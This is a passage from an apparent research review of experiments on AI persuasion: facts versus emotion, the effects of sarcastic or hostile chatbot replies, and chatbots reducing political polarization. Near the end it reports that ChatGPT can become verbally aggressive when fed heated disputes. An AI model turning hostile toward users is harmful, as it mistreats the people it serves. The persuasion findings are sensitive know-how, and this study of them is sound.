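| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 2 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The information prompt had no advantage when averaged over the models, and it made the GPT models much less persuasive. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helped Claude and Grok, but in the first experiment those gains were less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

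These results seriously challenge the idea that more facts always persuade better. They do not show that emotion works better than facts, because the plain prompt allowed both, and chatbots given that prompt still made factual claims, though they cited less evidence and appealed to moral values more often. One way to reconcile the two sets of findings is that a persuasive AI needs some facts, but pushing it to supply more can crowd out other things that help.

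Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations on ten strategies to see which were associated with attitude change. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive association, and challenging or rebutting the user had the strongest negative one. The researchers warn against reading these associations as causes. The AI may have suggested actions mainly to people it had already persuaded, and argued more with people who resisted.

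### Emotional, narrative and moral arguments

Jordan Sheen's master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), compares emotional and moral arguments more directly. Sheen asked 632 Americans whether buying and selling kidneys should be legal, an unusual issue on which few people have firm opinions. Most participants then talked with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that argued for legalization in messages of up to 100 words, while a control group wrote a paragraph about their own views.

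The chatbot used one of four kinds of argument: utilitarian (about the overall good of society), deontological (about moral duty), emotional or narrative. The table shows the change in attitudes from their starting point each time Sheen measured them, as effect sizes (d).

| Argument | Right after the chat | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
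| Deontological | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Emotional | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Narrative | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

(The first narrative figure is a calculation from the test statistic in the thesis.)

In Sheen's study, "intuitive" arguments, meaning emotional and narrative ones, changed attitudes about as much as "rational" ones, although Sheen had expected them to have a larger effect. Attitudes moved by an average of 0.58 points on the nine-point scale after intuitive arguments and 0.55 after rational ones. Combining emotional appeals with stories may have hidden a difference between the two, since stories initially had about twice the effect.

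The thesis also reports that only narratives still had a significant effect after seven weeks. This is weak evidence that the effects of stories last longer, because the effects by then ranged only from 0.14 to 0.22, each group had about 90 people, and the differences between the groups were not significant.

None of the four chatbots was specifically told to supply as many facts as possible, so the thesis cannot show whether facts would have done better. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested both emotional and factual prompts. In its second experiment, a chatbot tried to persuade UK adults to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. The chatbot's eight strategies included arousing emotion and giving information about the issue. Participants' ratings afterwards suggested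 that each strategy had generally produced the intended reaction.

The information prompt was again the most effective at changing attitudes but the least effective at getting people to sign, although it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. The emotional prompt raised the rate by between 16.2 and 20.6 points. A prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points, followed by one that helped people plan when and how they would act, at 21.2 points.

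Facts may therefore be better suited to changing attitudes, and emotion to prompting action. In these experiments, attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signatures came mostly from people who did. People who already agree have less need for evidence and may only need encouragement to act. But the strategies differed much less in their effect on signing than on attitudes, so these results don't show that emotion is the key to political action.

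Other changes in how an AI presents its case have also had little effect. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that tailored or interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In an experiment reported in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), GPT-4 imitated the language and beliefs of a US political party, but these messages were about as persuasive as its ordinary ones.

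### Why might facts win?

Facts might persuade people because they are new and relevant, or because a long list of specific claims makes the AI look like an expert. An experiment that slowed an AI down offers some clues.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters. The researchers then coached the debaters and made some of the chatbots write at human speed and length, about 55 words every minute and a half. The slowed chatbots made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and they no longer had an advantage over the coached debaters.

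Slowing the AI lowered participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well understood they felt fell by only about 7 points. This fits the idea that information matters more than rapport, although slowing the AI reduced both.

In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were also no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. This is only a rough comparison because the persuaders chose their own approach, but it suggests that the weak results for AI storytelling are not only due to people finding an AI's stories hollow.

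Hackenburg and colleagues give several possible reasons why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list is also more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

Some of the results support the explanation that AI persuades people by appearing expert. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation also had almost no relationship with whether participants thought their partner had made things up. But a false claim is still new information to someone who believes it, so these findings do not rule out the other explanations.

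If people had just been overwhelmed, the AI's effect should also have faded unusually fast, since opinions adopted without much thought tend not to last. When the researchers contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect had mostly disappeared, but it lasted at least as well as the humans' effect.

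### What if only the wording is emotional?

Almost all of these experiments compared argumentative strategies, so the facts changed along with the tone. When a storytelling prompt does worse than an information prompt, this may be because the stories left less room for facts, not because people disliked their emotional tone. To separate these explanations, researchers need to reword an argument without changing its claims.

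Language models can make an argument more emotional fairly well without changing its reasoning. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) tested this by having several models rewrite arguments with loaded words, vivid language, imagery or storytelling. The reasoning almost always stayed the same. Loaded words added only four or five tokens (words or parts of words) to an argument on average, while storytelling added about 25.

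The emotional versions made people worse at noticing fallacies, or errors in reasoning. Emotional wording may therefore make the flaws in a bad argument harder to notice, even when the facts and logic stay the same. But missing a fallacy doesn't necessarily change someone's opinion, and an emotional appeal that hides the flaws in a weak argument might not make a strong one more persuasive.

Some evidence also suggests that the AI models that beat the debaters did not do so by sounding more certain. They used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders did, and differences in emphasis and hedging did not explain their advantage.

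## How do people respond to an AI that is sarcastic, rude or angry?

People tend to answer a rude reply rudely, and they think less of whoever wrote it. A sentence or two of sarcasm doesn't seem to change their opinion on the issue, but a paragraph of hostility may make them more determined to defend that opinion.

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which a language model wrote the hostile text but participants did not chat with an AI. Researchers have rarely tested openly rude assistants, and experiments with assistants that express anger about politics are even rarer. Even the "unreceptive" chatbot in Hruschka and Appel's first experiment was firm rather than insulting.

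### Sarcasm in an online argument

Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues ran the most careful test of a disrespectful tone. In July and August 2023, they asked supporters of the main parties in the United States and Britain to imagine writing a social media post about a political issue that mattered to them. GPT-4 then wrote a counterargument, which participants read as a reply from another social media user. The main analysis covers the 3,303 people who answered the counterargument.

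Each counterargument was respectful or disrespectful, based on evidence or emotion, and open or resistant to compromise, in random combination. Its supposed author backed the participant's party, backed the opposing party or mentioned no party. The respectful replies disagreed strongly but used phrases such as "with respect," while the disrespectful ones ridiculed the participant's position with phrases such as "Utter nonsense."

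The researchers counted a participant's answer as high-quality if it contained no disrespect or partisan attack and either gave a clear reason for the participant's position or showed willingness to compromise. The table shows how three features of the counterargument affected the answers and the participants' views.

| Outcome | Respect instead of disrespect | Evidence instead of emotion | Openness to compromise |
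|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality answers | 9 percentage points more | 6 percentage points more | 5 percentage points more |
| Disrespectful answers | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Openness to other views | Higher | Higher | No significant effect |
| Strength of opinion | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Certainty of opinion | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
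| Polarization | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Clicking a link to learn more | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Leaving out the party label added another 4 to 5 points to the share of high-quality answers. Adding up the separate effects in a statistical model gives an estimated share of 47% when all four features were favorable and 24% when all four were unfavorable. Roughly 150 people saw each of these combinations, and the observed shares were 47% and 29%.

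Respect had the largest effect of any single feature, partly because of how quality was defined. A disrespectful answer could never count as high-quality, so some of the 9 points probably come from people being less rude rather than arguing better.

### People answer in the tone they receive

Participants mirrored the counterarguments in several ways. Disrespect made them more disrespectful, evidence led them to give more reasons, and openness to compromise made them more willing to compromise. When a counterargument's author claimed to support the opposing party, participants were more likely to attack that party or its supporters.

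Some features also had effects beyond mirroring. For example, people were less rude to an author who gave evidence or was open to compromise, whatever the tone of the opening sentence. An assistant could therefore reduce hostility by giving evidence or being open to compromise, as well as by being polite.

Participants also thought disrespectful authors were less open-minded, less constructive, more extreme and less well informed about politics, and they rated these authors' arguments as weaker. The arguments were no worse on average, so sarcasm evidently makes an author seem less competent even when the case is just as good.

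These judgments may explain the mirroring. Participants who thought the author argued well or was open-minded were more likely to write a high-quality answer, perhaps because they thought a serious answer was worth the effort. But this is only a correlation, and people who were already in a generous mood might both judge the author kindly and write a better answer.

Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues found no sign that ridicule makes people ignore everything else in a reply. Evidence and openness to compromise improved the answers by about as much in disrespectful replies as in respectful ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results, but it suggests that a rude reply with good evidence is still better than a rude reply without any.

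### Tone changed the conversation but not the opinion

Tone affected people's behavior but had no detectable effect on their opinions. Respectful replies did not make people hold their position less strongly or feel less certain of it, even though the researchers had tried to leave room for change by asking participants whether they agreed with an especially strong version of their own view, containing words such as "must" or "in all circumstances."

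One possible reason is that participants had picked issues they cared about, on which people are hard to persuade. Everyone also read a counterargument, so the experiment compares polite replies with rude ones but cannot show whether either kind changed opinions compared with no reply.

About half of the participants clicked the link for more information, whatever the tone. Tone also didn't affect polarization, either in people's views across ten political issues or in the gap between their feelings towards the two main parties. Only the party label showed some sign of an effect, with polarization slightly lower after a counterargument from someone in the participant's own party.

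Openness was the one attitude that tone changed. The measure combined three questions about whether there are valid reasons to disagree on the issue, whether opponents are less intelligent, and whether opponents don't know what they are talking about. The last two are about the people on the other side, so a sarcastic reply may have made participants think less of their opponents on that issue, even though it did not change how they felt about the parties.

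### When hostility hardens a position

*Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) used much harsher language and found that hostility can affect people's convictions. The study looked for "backfire," which happens when an argument against a view makes people hold it more strongly. Velez and Liu asked Americans to name a political issue they cared deeply about, then used OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to write arguments against each person's position.

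In the first two experiments, participants read short, fairly neutral arguments, which did not backfire. In the third, people who read a passionate but civil paragraph written by GPT-3.5 agreed with their original position less strongly than people who read an unrelated text, by half a point on a seven-point scale. A strongly worded argument can therefore soften a deeply held view if it stays civil.

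For the fourth experiment, Velez and Liu told the model to write something "emotionally charged" that "directly attacks what the person said." One participant wanted free public universities. The reply called the idea "absolutely absurd" and ended by saying it was time to "stop expecting handouts."

Most participants had already given the highest possible rating for the strength of their view, so any hardening would have been hard to detect. Velez and Liu therefore used two new measures. "Defense" was how willing people were to defend their position, for example in a public interview or a campus speech. "Extremity" was how willing they were to make sacrifices for it. The fifth experiment used the same measures and included both hostile and civil arguments. The table shows how scores differed from those of people who read an unrelated text.

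| Experiment | Participants | Argument | Defense (points) | Extremity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,017 | Hostile | 0.19 higher | 0.18 higher |
| 5 | 1,922 | Hostile | 0.02 lower (not significant) | 0.20 higher |
| 5 | 1,922 | Civil | 0.22 lower | 0.09 higher (not significant) |

(The participant numbers for experiment 5 are for the whole experiment.)

The hostile arguments made people more extreme in both the fourth and fifth experiments. In the fourth, the effect was 56% as large as the gap in extremity between people with low and high political knowledge. Hostile arguments also increased defense in the fourth experiment, but had no effect on it in the fifth, where the civil argument reduced it.

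Velez and Liu compared civil and hostile arguments with the unrelated text, but not directly with each other. A rough calculation from their standard errors, assuming equal group sizes, suggests that the difference between civil and hostile arguments in the fifth experiment is unlikely to be due to chance for defense, but could be for extremity. The study is therefore better evidence that hostility can stop an argument from softening people's views than that civil and hostile arguments differ on every measure.

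Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues may have found no effect on opinions because their disrespectful replies contained only a sentence or two of mockery, while Velez and Liu's participants read a whole paragraph of attack. The studies also measured different things, and people can become more willing to fight for a statement without changing how much they agree with it.

However, Velez and Liu's hostile arguments also contained more moralizing language than the civil ones, and some added accusations, such as the remark about handouts. People may have reacted to these accusations as well as to the angry tone.

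*The Fairest Test*, a later essay about the project, calls backfire an "interesting corner case," since people usually move towards the evidence. Backfire is unlikely when an AI assistant politely disagrees with users, though it might occur with a chatbot designed to attack them.

Velez and Liu suggest that a tit-for-tat process could explain this, in which people return the aggression they receive and become more entrenched as the argument escalates. This would fit the mirroring that Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues observed, although participants in Velez and Liu's experiments had no opponent to reply to.

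### Is rudeness different when it comes from a chatbot?

People may take an insult from a machine less seriously than one from a person. *Does it matter who is rude?* (Ludlage, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, tested this with 104 people, who chatted about everyday topics for about four minutes. They all talked to GPT-5 mini, but some believed they were talking to another participant. The model was either friendly, or dismissive and argumentative.

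Participants then rated their emotions from 1 to 5. The table shows their average anger and an average of six negative emotions, including anger.

| Supposed partner | Tone | Anger | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Polite | 1.49 | 1.75 |
| Chatbot | Rude | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| Human | Polite | 1.58 | 1.79 |
| Human | Rude | 3.65 | 3.20 |

Rudeness made people angrier even when they knew they were talking to a chatbot, but the increase was larger when they believed they were talking to a human. In written comments, some people said the rude chatbot was funny or sassy, while those who thought a human had been rude to them were more likely to describe feeling attacked.

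The difference between the human and chatbot labels is uncertain. It was significant for anger but not for negative emotions as a whole, and Ludlage tested twelve emotions, so one was more likely to show a difference by chance. Only 45 of the 104 people had a rude conversation. If some others quit because they strongly disliked the rudeness, the averages would understate its effect.

The experiment also cannot separate the effects of rudeness and disagreement, because the polite version chatted kindly about subjects such as hobbies while the rude one challenged what people said. Some of the anger could come from being contradicted. The thesis measured emotions but not opinions, so it provides no evidence about persuasion.

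Still, the result is a reason to be careful about applying Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues' findings to AI assistants, because their participants thought the sarcasm came from a person. If people are more forgiving of a machine, a sarcastic assistant might provoke fewer rude answers than a sarcastic stranger does. But users may expect better manners from a product designed to help them.

A user's opinion of a chatbot is a poor guide to the chatbot's influence. In an experiment on charitable giving, *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), 360 people talked to chatbots that differed in several ways, including whether they were optimistic or pessimistic. The pessimistic ones left people in a worse mood and seemed less trustworthy and competent, yet people tended to donate more after talking to them. Pessimism about a cause is very different from rudeness to the user, so this doesn't mean that insults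 would raise money.

Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) suggest in *Antagonistic AI* that a confrontational AI might sometimes help users build resilience or question their assumptions. They developed the idea partly through a workshop in which participants designed fictional AI systems, and they did not measure whether such systems help anyone. In the sarcasm results, ridicule made people less open to other views, which gives some reason to doubt that antagonism would help in political arguments. But someone who has asked for a blunt AI to argue with may react differently from someone who is mocked unexpectedly. Cai and colleagues treat consent as a condition for using antagonism responsibly.

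### What about anger?

Sarcasm and anger are both hostile, but sarcasm usually implies that the other person is foolish, while anger implies that they have done or said something wrong. Anger can also show that the speaker takes the matter seriously. An angry reply would probably provoke hostile answers, as a sarcastic one does. It is less clear that an angry reply would make its author seem uninformed, because that effect may be particular to mockery.

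Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues' experiment does not settle how people respond to an angry AI, because the analysis grouped angry replies with sad and frustrated ones. None of these emotional replies contained an argument, so the 6-point advantage of evidence could come entirely from giving people something to respond to. Velez and Liu's hostile paragraphs are closer to real outrage, but they combined anger with contempt and accusations.

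Researchers studied machines that express anger well before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, mostly in negotiations. *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*, by de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, examined how a computer's expressions of these emotions affect people who negotiate with it. In *Agent or Avatar?*, people conceded more to an angry virtual negotiator than to a neutral one. The virtual negotiators also had more influence when people believed a human controlled them, which fits the larger effect of the human label on anger in Ludlage's thesis.

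Anger seems to have a different effect when people see the dispute as moral. In *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation*, Dehghani, Carnevale and Gratch (2014) showed people angry or sad facial expressions during a negotiation. People who attached moral significance to what they were negotiating over conceded less in response to anger and more in response to sadness.

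Many political disagreements resemble the moral case more than bargaining over a price. An AI that expresses anger about a user's view on abortion might therefore make the user hold that view more firmly, while one that expresses sadness might not. This is only a guess, because people can make a concession without changing their minds, and a facial expression differs from an angry paragraph. To test it, researchers would need to compare calm, sad, angry and sarcastic versions of the same chatbot.

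### When the user is the rude one

The tone users take with an AI may affect both its answers and how they treat other people. For *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) recruited 200 Americans with supervisory jobs to work on two tasks with GPT-4o. One group had to praise the model and tell it to feel proud of its answers, another had to get angry with it, a third had to blame it and tell it to feel ashamed, and a fourth had to stay neutral.

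The first task was to write a public statement for a toy company whose product had led to health complaints. After the first draft, participants used their assigned tone to ask for improvements twice. Four raters, who didn't know which tone each participant had used, scored the improvement from 1 to 5.

The model's work scored an average of 3.70 after praise, 3.53 after anger, 3.32 after blame and 2.84 after neutral requests. Only the scores for praise and anger were significantly higher than the neutral score. The researchers excluded 64 people from this analysis for not following the instructions, so the groups were fairly small.

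In the second task, participants asked GPT-4o for advice on a company's dilemma. The company could warn its customers, which might destroy the business and cost 200 jobs, or stay silent and leave the public at risk. GPT-4o put less emphasis on the public interest when users were angry than when they were neutral (2.65 compared with 3.36). It put less emphasis on the company's interests when users blamed the model (1.08 compared with 1.78). These averages come from the paper's results, but its abstract describes the effects differently. The differences across all four groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so they need confirmation.

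Finally, participants had to write an email, without using AI, to an imaginary employee, Jamie, who had admitted forgetting an important product test. To catch anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious." They removed the 19 emails that contained the word, leaving 151.

People who had blamed ChatGPT wrote harsher emails than people who had praised it. Raters scored their emails higher for negative emotion (2.21 vs. 1.38), hostility (2.08 vs. 1.21) and disappointment (2.78 vs. 1.61).

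Bernays and colleagues interpret this as a carry-over from how people talk to AI to how they talk to each other. But they report no significant difference between the blame and neutral groups, so blaming the AI may have made people harsher, praising it may have made them kinder, or both. The email also came just after the tasks and was about another disappointing performance, so people may have reused language they had been practicing. The experiment cannot show whether the habit would last until the next day.

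Together with the mirroring results, this raises the possibility that a rude AI makes a user ruder and the user then takes it out on someone else. Neither experiment tested both steps. Bernays and colleagues told people to be hostile, whereas a user provoked by a sarcastic chatbot might feel better after answering back.

The AI can also become hostile in response to a hostile user. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* reports that ChatGPT could become verbally aggressive when researchers fed it real-life disputes one turn at a time. Its training discourages impoliteness, but it also learned to imitate human conversation, in which people often return insults. A heated exchange could therefore make an assistant hostile even if its system prompt contains no such instruction.

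## Can talking with an AI make political opponents dislike each other less?

A short conversation with an AI can make people feel slightly warmer towards those who disagree with them, and the AI's tone affects these feelings more than it affects opinions. But the effect is small, and in the experiments with a follow-up weeks later, it had disappeared. People can also become more moderate without liking their opponents any better, or like them better without changing their own opinion.

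### The same side of the argument in two tones

In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, the political chatbots all argued against the participant but differed in how receptive they were. Participants used the feeling thermometer and also rated how selfish, hypocritical, mean, open-minded, intelligent and empathetic a person who disagreed with them would be. The table gives the effect sizes (d) for both experiments combined, with the chat about firefighters as the control.

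| Outcome | Receptive, listening bot vs. control | Unreceptive bot vs. control | Receptive, listening bot vs. unreceptive bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| More moderate opinion on the issue | 0.27 | 0.28 | No significant difference |
| Warmer feelings towards opponents | 0.23 | About −0.32 | 0.55 |
| Better opinion of opponents' character | 0.31 | About 0 | 0.31 |

(The two approximate figures come from subtracting one comparison from another.)

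Tone made no detectable difference to opinions. Both political bots made people's views more moderate than the control chat did, and by almost the same amount. This effect on opinions is clear only when the experiments are combined, because the groups in the first one did not differ significantly. In the second experiment, people with a positive attitude to AI didn't respond more than others.

Feelings depended much more on tone, and the thermometer figures imply that the unreceptive bot did some harm. The receptive bot left people 0.23 warmer towards their opponents than the control chat about firefighters did, and 0.55 warmer than the unreceptive bot did. The unreceptive bot therefore left people about 0.32 colder than the control chat did, which accounts for more than half of the difference between the two political bots.

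Hruschka and Appel also warn that an unreceptive AI could "fuel polarization," but the harm appears on only one of their two measures. On the other, ratings of opponents' character, the receptive bot led the unreceptive bot and the control chat by the same amount, so those two did about equally well.

In points, these effects are modest. A rough calculation from the coefficients for the second experiment suggests that the receptive, listening bot left people about 6 points warmer on the 100-point thermometer than the unreceptive bot did, and 3 or 4 points warmer than the control chat did. (The effect sizes look larger because Hruschka and Appel calculated them from changes in the ratings, which vary less than the ratings themselves.)

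Hruschka and Appel start from the theory that people apply the same social habits to machines as to each other, so someone who has just had a pleasant disagreement with a chatbot may expect a human opponent to be more pleasant too. In the second experiment, people felt more mutual warmth with the listening bot, and this feeling statistically accounted for part of the improvement in their ratings of opponents' character. It did not significantly account for the thermometer results. The researchers measured this warmth after the chat, so it may be a sign that the conversation had gone well rather than the reason feelings improved.

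### Is receptive wording enough?

In the first experiment, the bot that used receptive wording without active listening did no better than the control chat on the thermometer (d = −0.01). Its 0.21 lead on the ratings of opponents' character was not significant. But it did better than the unreceptive bot on both measures, by 0.55 and 0.33.

Receptive wording may therefore prevent an argument from making people colder towards their opponents, without making them warmer than a chat about firefighters would. Asking questions might provide that extra benefit. This is uncertain because each group had only about 127 people, and Hruschka and Appel dropped this bot from the second experiment after finding that the two receptive bots had similar effects. The listening bot's results are better partly because it was tested on twice as many people.

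Questions also invite users to explain their views, and people may enjoy being asked, whatever the tone of the reply.

### Humility and willingness to talk

Talking with the receptive, listening bot also increased intellectual humility (d = 0.26). People whose humility rose tended to become more moderate, and Hruschka and Appel conclude that humility helped change their opinions. The rise in humility can't have been the main reason, though, because the unreceptive bot made opinions just as moderate. The estimated effect through humility was only 0.04 points on a 0-to-5 scale of issue polarization. People who were humbler before the chat did not become more moderate than others.

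Compared with people who talked to the unreceptive bot, those who talked to the listening bot were more willing to talk to a human who disagreed with them (d = 0.29) and much more willing to talk to the same AI again (d = 1.35). Hruschka and Appel made these comparisons only with the unreceptive bot, so the listening bot may have made people more willing, or the unreceptive bot may have made them less willing.

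The second experiment also tested how people actually wrote to someone else, since it is easy to say in a survey that one would talk to an opponent. During the chat, participants mirrored the bot's receptive wording, much as people mirrored sarcasm in Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues' experiment. The researchers then asked them to reply to another participant's opinion on a different topic. In these replies, those who had talked with the listening bot were no more receptive than the others.

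Hruschka and Appel measured everything right after the chat, so it is unclear whether the warmer feelings lasted even a day. They also caution that reducing polarization could do harm if, for example, a bot makes people more sympathetic to a side that wants to deny a minority equal rights. They chose four issues on which they thought more moderate views were a reasonable goal.

### More moderate opinions, but few changes in feelings

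In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) tested chatbots explicitly designed to move people towards the middle. In the first experiment, 811 Americans rated how much support the next US administration should give Ukraine, from 1 (none) to 7 (whatever it takes to win). The midpoint, 4, meant keeping support at its current level, and Walter excluded people who had already chosen it.

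Participants then talked with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. One version tried to persuade them to choose the midpoint, using fact-checked arguments suited to their side. The other version, which Walter calls neutral, was told to validate their opinions by supporting their existing view with facts and making them more confident in it. Both prompts asked for simple, friendly language and told the model that participants must like it. The two versions therefore differed much more in stance than in tone.

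About 33% of people moved closer to the midpoint after talking with the persuasive version, compared with 9% after talking with the validating one. On average, the persuasive version reduced people's distance from the midpoint by 0.39 points more than the validating one did, out of a possible 3. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative shrank from 1.86 to 1.58 points in the persuasive group and stayed about the same in the validating group. However, DeliberationBench, a test of how AI models influence users' views, found no fall in the partisan gap.

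Comparing a persuasive bot with one that tries to strengthen people's views could exaggerate the benefit of persuasion. The exaggeration was probably small in this case, because only 7% of the people who talked with the validating bot moved further from the midpoint.

About a month later, Walter surveyed 70% of the participants again, using a different researcher name and survey design so that they would not connect it with the experiment. Those who had talked with the persuasive bot still held more moderate opinions on Ukraine. The effect on opinions was the same among those who returned as in the full sample, so selective dropout is unlikely to explain the result.

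The conversation had much less effect on feelings. Compared with people who had talked with the validating bot, those who had talked with the persuasive bot felt no warmer towards people with a very different opinion and were no more likely to think their opponents shared their moral values. They did say they understood their opponents better.

Hruschka and Appel's listening bot improved feelings toward political opponents, while Walter's friendly, persuasive bot did not. One possible reason is that Walter's bot did little listening. It began by asking for the user's reasons, but was then prompted to make clear that it was providing arguments, not asking for the user's opinion. It also argued for a compromise rather than the opposing side, so it gave people no example of a likable opponent. The studies also used different comparison groups, and a bot that agrees with people might itself affect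 how they feel about their opponents.

### An AI, a paid human or a page of text

In Walter's second experiment, about 840 people, none of them neutral, said whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. Some then talked with GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them; some talked with a human from the other side of the issue; and some read a list of arguments. The human persuaders could use the same list and earned a $1 bonus if they moved their partner closer to the middle.

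Opinions became significantly more moderate after the AI chat and after the text, but not after the human chat. The differences between the three groups were not significant. The study also had no control group without persuasion, so regression to the mean could account for part of the change, especially since Walter had excluded everyone who started in the middle.

People enjoyed the AI chat most and felt that it addressed their concerns best, but it was no better than the text at changing opinions. Argyle et al. (2025) similarly found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Walter found that opinions changed more among people who said they had learned something and trusted the source. Enjoyment did not predict opinion change once Walter accounted for these factors.

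The AI chat had a small advantage in how people saw their opponents. After it, people's agreement that opponents shared their moral values rose by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. Warmth towards opponents also rose, but this was statistically significant only by a looser standard than usual. People felt they understood their opponents less well after the human chat or the text, but not after the AI chat.

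The paid persuaders changed too, becoming slightly more moderate even though their job was to change someone else's mind. But they said they understood their opponents less well than before, and they felt slightly colder towards them. Trying to persuade a real opponent can evidently reduce goodwill towards them, even when the aim is moderation.

Walter also let participants share a dollar with someone from the other side of the immigration issue. Participants in every group gave an average of between 20 and 25 cents, so the AI's small effect on attitudes did not make people noticeably more generous.

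### What if the AI speaks for a political party?

A chatbot that disagrees with someone can seem like a political opponent, even if it doesn't mention a party. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* varied the chatbot's party and stance independently. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue and discussed it with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to represent the participant's own party or the other party, and to agree or disagree with the participant. All four versions had instructions to be civil.

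The researchers expected the most effective conversations to be the surprising ones, in which someone from the participant's own party disagrees or someone from the other party agrees. Affective polarization, measured as the gap between people's ratings of the two parties, averaged 47.5 points before the chat. The table compares each chatbot with one from the participant's own party that agreed with them.

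| Chatbot | Difference in warmth (points) | Warmth towards own party (points) | Warmth towards other party (points) | Satisfaction with the chat (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | 3.1 smaller | 2.3 lower | About 0.8 higher | 0.80 lower |
| Other party, agrees | 5.3 smaller | 1.0 lower | 4.3 higher | 0.28 lower |
| Other party, disagrees | 3.0 smaller | About 0.7 lower | 2.3 higher | 0.71 lower |

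(The approximate figures come from subtracting one effect from another.)

The chatbot from the other party that agreed with users had the largest effect, mainly by making people like the other party more. For comparison, the study cites an estimate that a two-point fall in this measure would reverse about three years of growing hostility between American partisans.

By contrast, the chatbot that disagreed but was from the participant's own party reduced polarization mainly by making people like their own party less. Its effect was significant only among Democrats.

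The chatbot that came from the other party and disagreed with people is the version most relevant to an assistant that politely disagrees with users. It seemed to make people warmer towards that party, but this effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. The researchers suggest that its instruction to stay civil may have caused some of the initial effect. Hruschka and Appel's results give more reason to expect a benefit from polite disagreement, though their listening bot did more than stay civil, and their participants rated a person who disagreed with them on one issue instead of rating a whole party.

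The results do not show whether these conversations would reduce polarization compared with having no political conversation. The researchers compared them with talking to an agreeable ally, which might have increased polarization. Every chatbot also had to be civil, so the experiment did not test the effect of a rude ally or opponent.

The chatbots had no significant effect on how extreme people's own opinions were. But on a 100-point scale, people who had talked with an agreeing chatbot from the other party rated the two parties about 10 points closer on the issue than people who had talked with an agreeing chatbot from their own party did. Learning that opponents are less extreme than expected may therefore improve feelings toward them without any persuasion.

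The researchers surveyed 82% of the participants again at least four weeks later, and all the effects on warmth had disappeared. The only lasting effect was that people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still thought the party was further from their position.

People were also most satisfied, and most willing to have a similar discussion again, after talking with the ally who agreed with them, although these conversations did least to reduce polarization. Users who can choose their chatbot may therefore avoid the ones that would make them feel warmer towards opponents.

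### Debate or discussion?

Hruschka and Appel's results suggest that a more combative AI would make people like their opponents less. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues found in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (2026) that the effect depends on what the user is doing.

In one experiment, 469 Americans argued with GPT-5.1 about issues such as voting by mail or drilling for oil and gas. The model asked some participants to defend their own view and others to argue against it, and it always took the opposite side. In the debate version, it kept trying to win and used phrases such as "No offense, but…". In the discussion version, it looked for common ground and said things like "Help me see what I'm missing…".

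The researchers measured how much better people rated those who agreed with them than those who disagreed. When participants defended their own view, this difference shrank by 0.34 standard deviations after a debate and by 0.27 after a discussion. These two effects did not differ significantly, although the researchers had expected the debate to backfire.

This seems to conflict with the coldness that Hruschka and Appel's unreceptive bot caused. The difference may be due to framing, since Zhu and colleagues presented the task as a role-playing game in which participants imagined meeting an outspoken acquaintance at a party. People may take less offense at an aggressive opponent in a game. The AI also ended both versions by commenting on the merits of the participant's arguments, which could have softened the debate. The estimates were imprecise enough that the experiment could have missed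 a modest difference.

When participants argued against their own view, the discussion improved their feelings towards opponents more than the debate did (d = 0.26). It also led to higher scores for perspective-taking and support for democratic norms. Zhu and colleagues had predicted that cooperation would make people feel safer in this difficult role. Another possible reason is that the AI was defending the participant's real opinion. In the debate, it forcefully attacked the other side's case, which may have reminded participants why they disagreed with that side.

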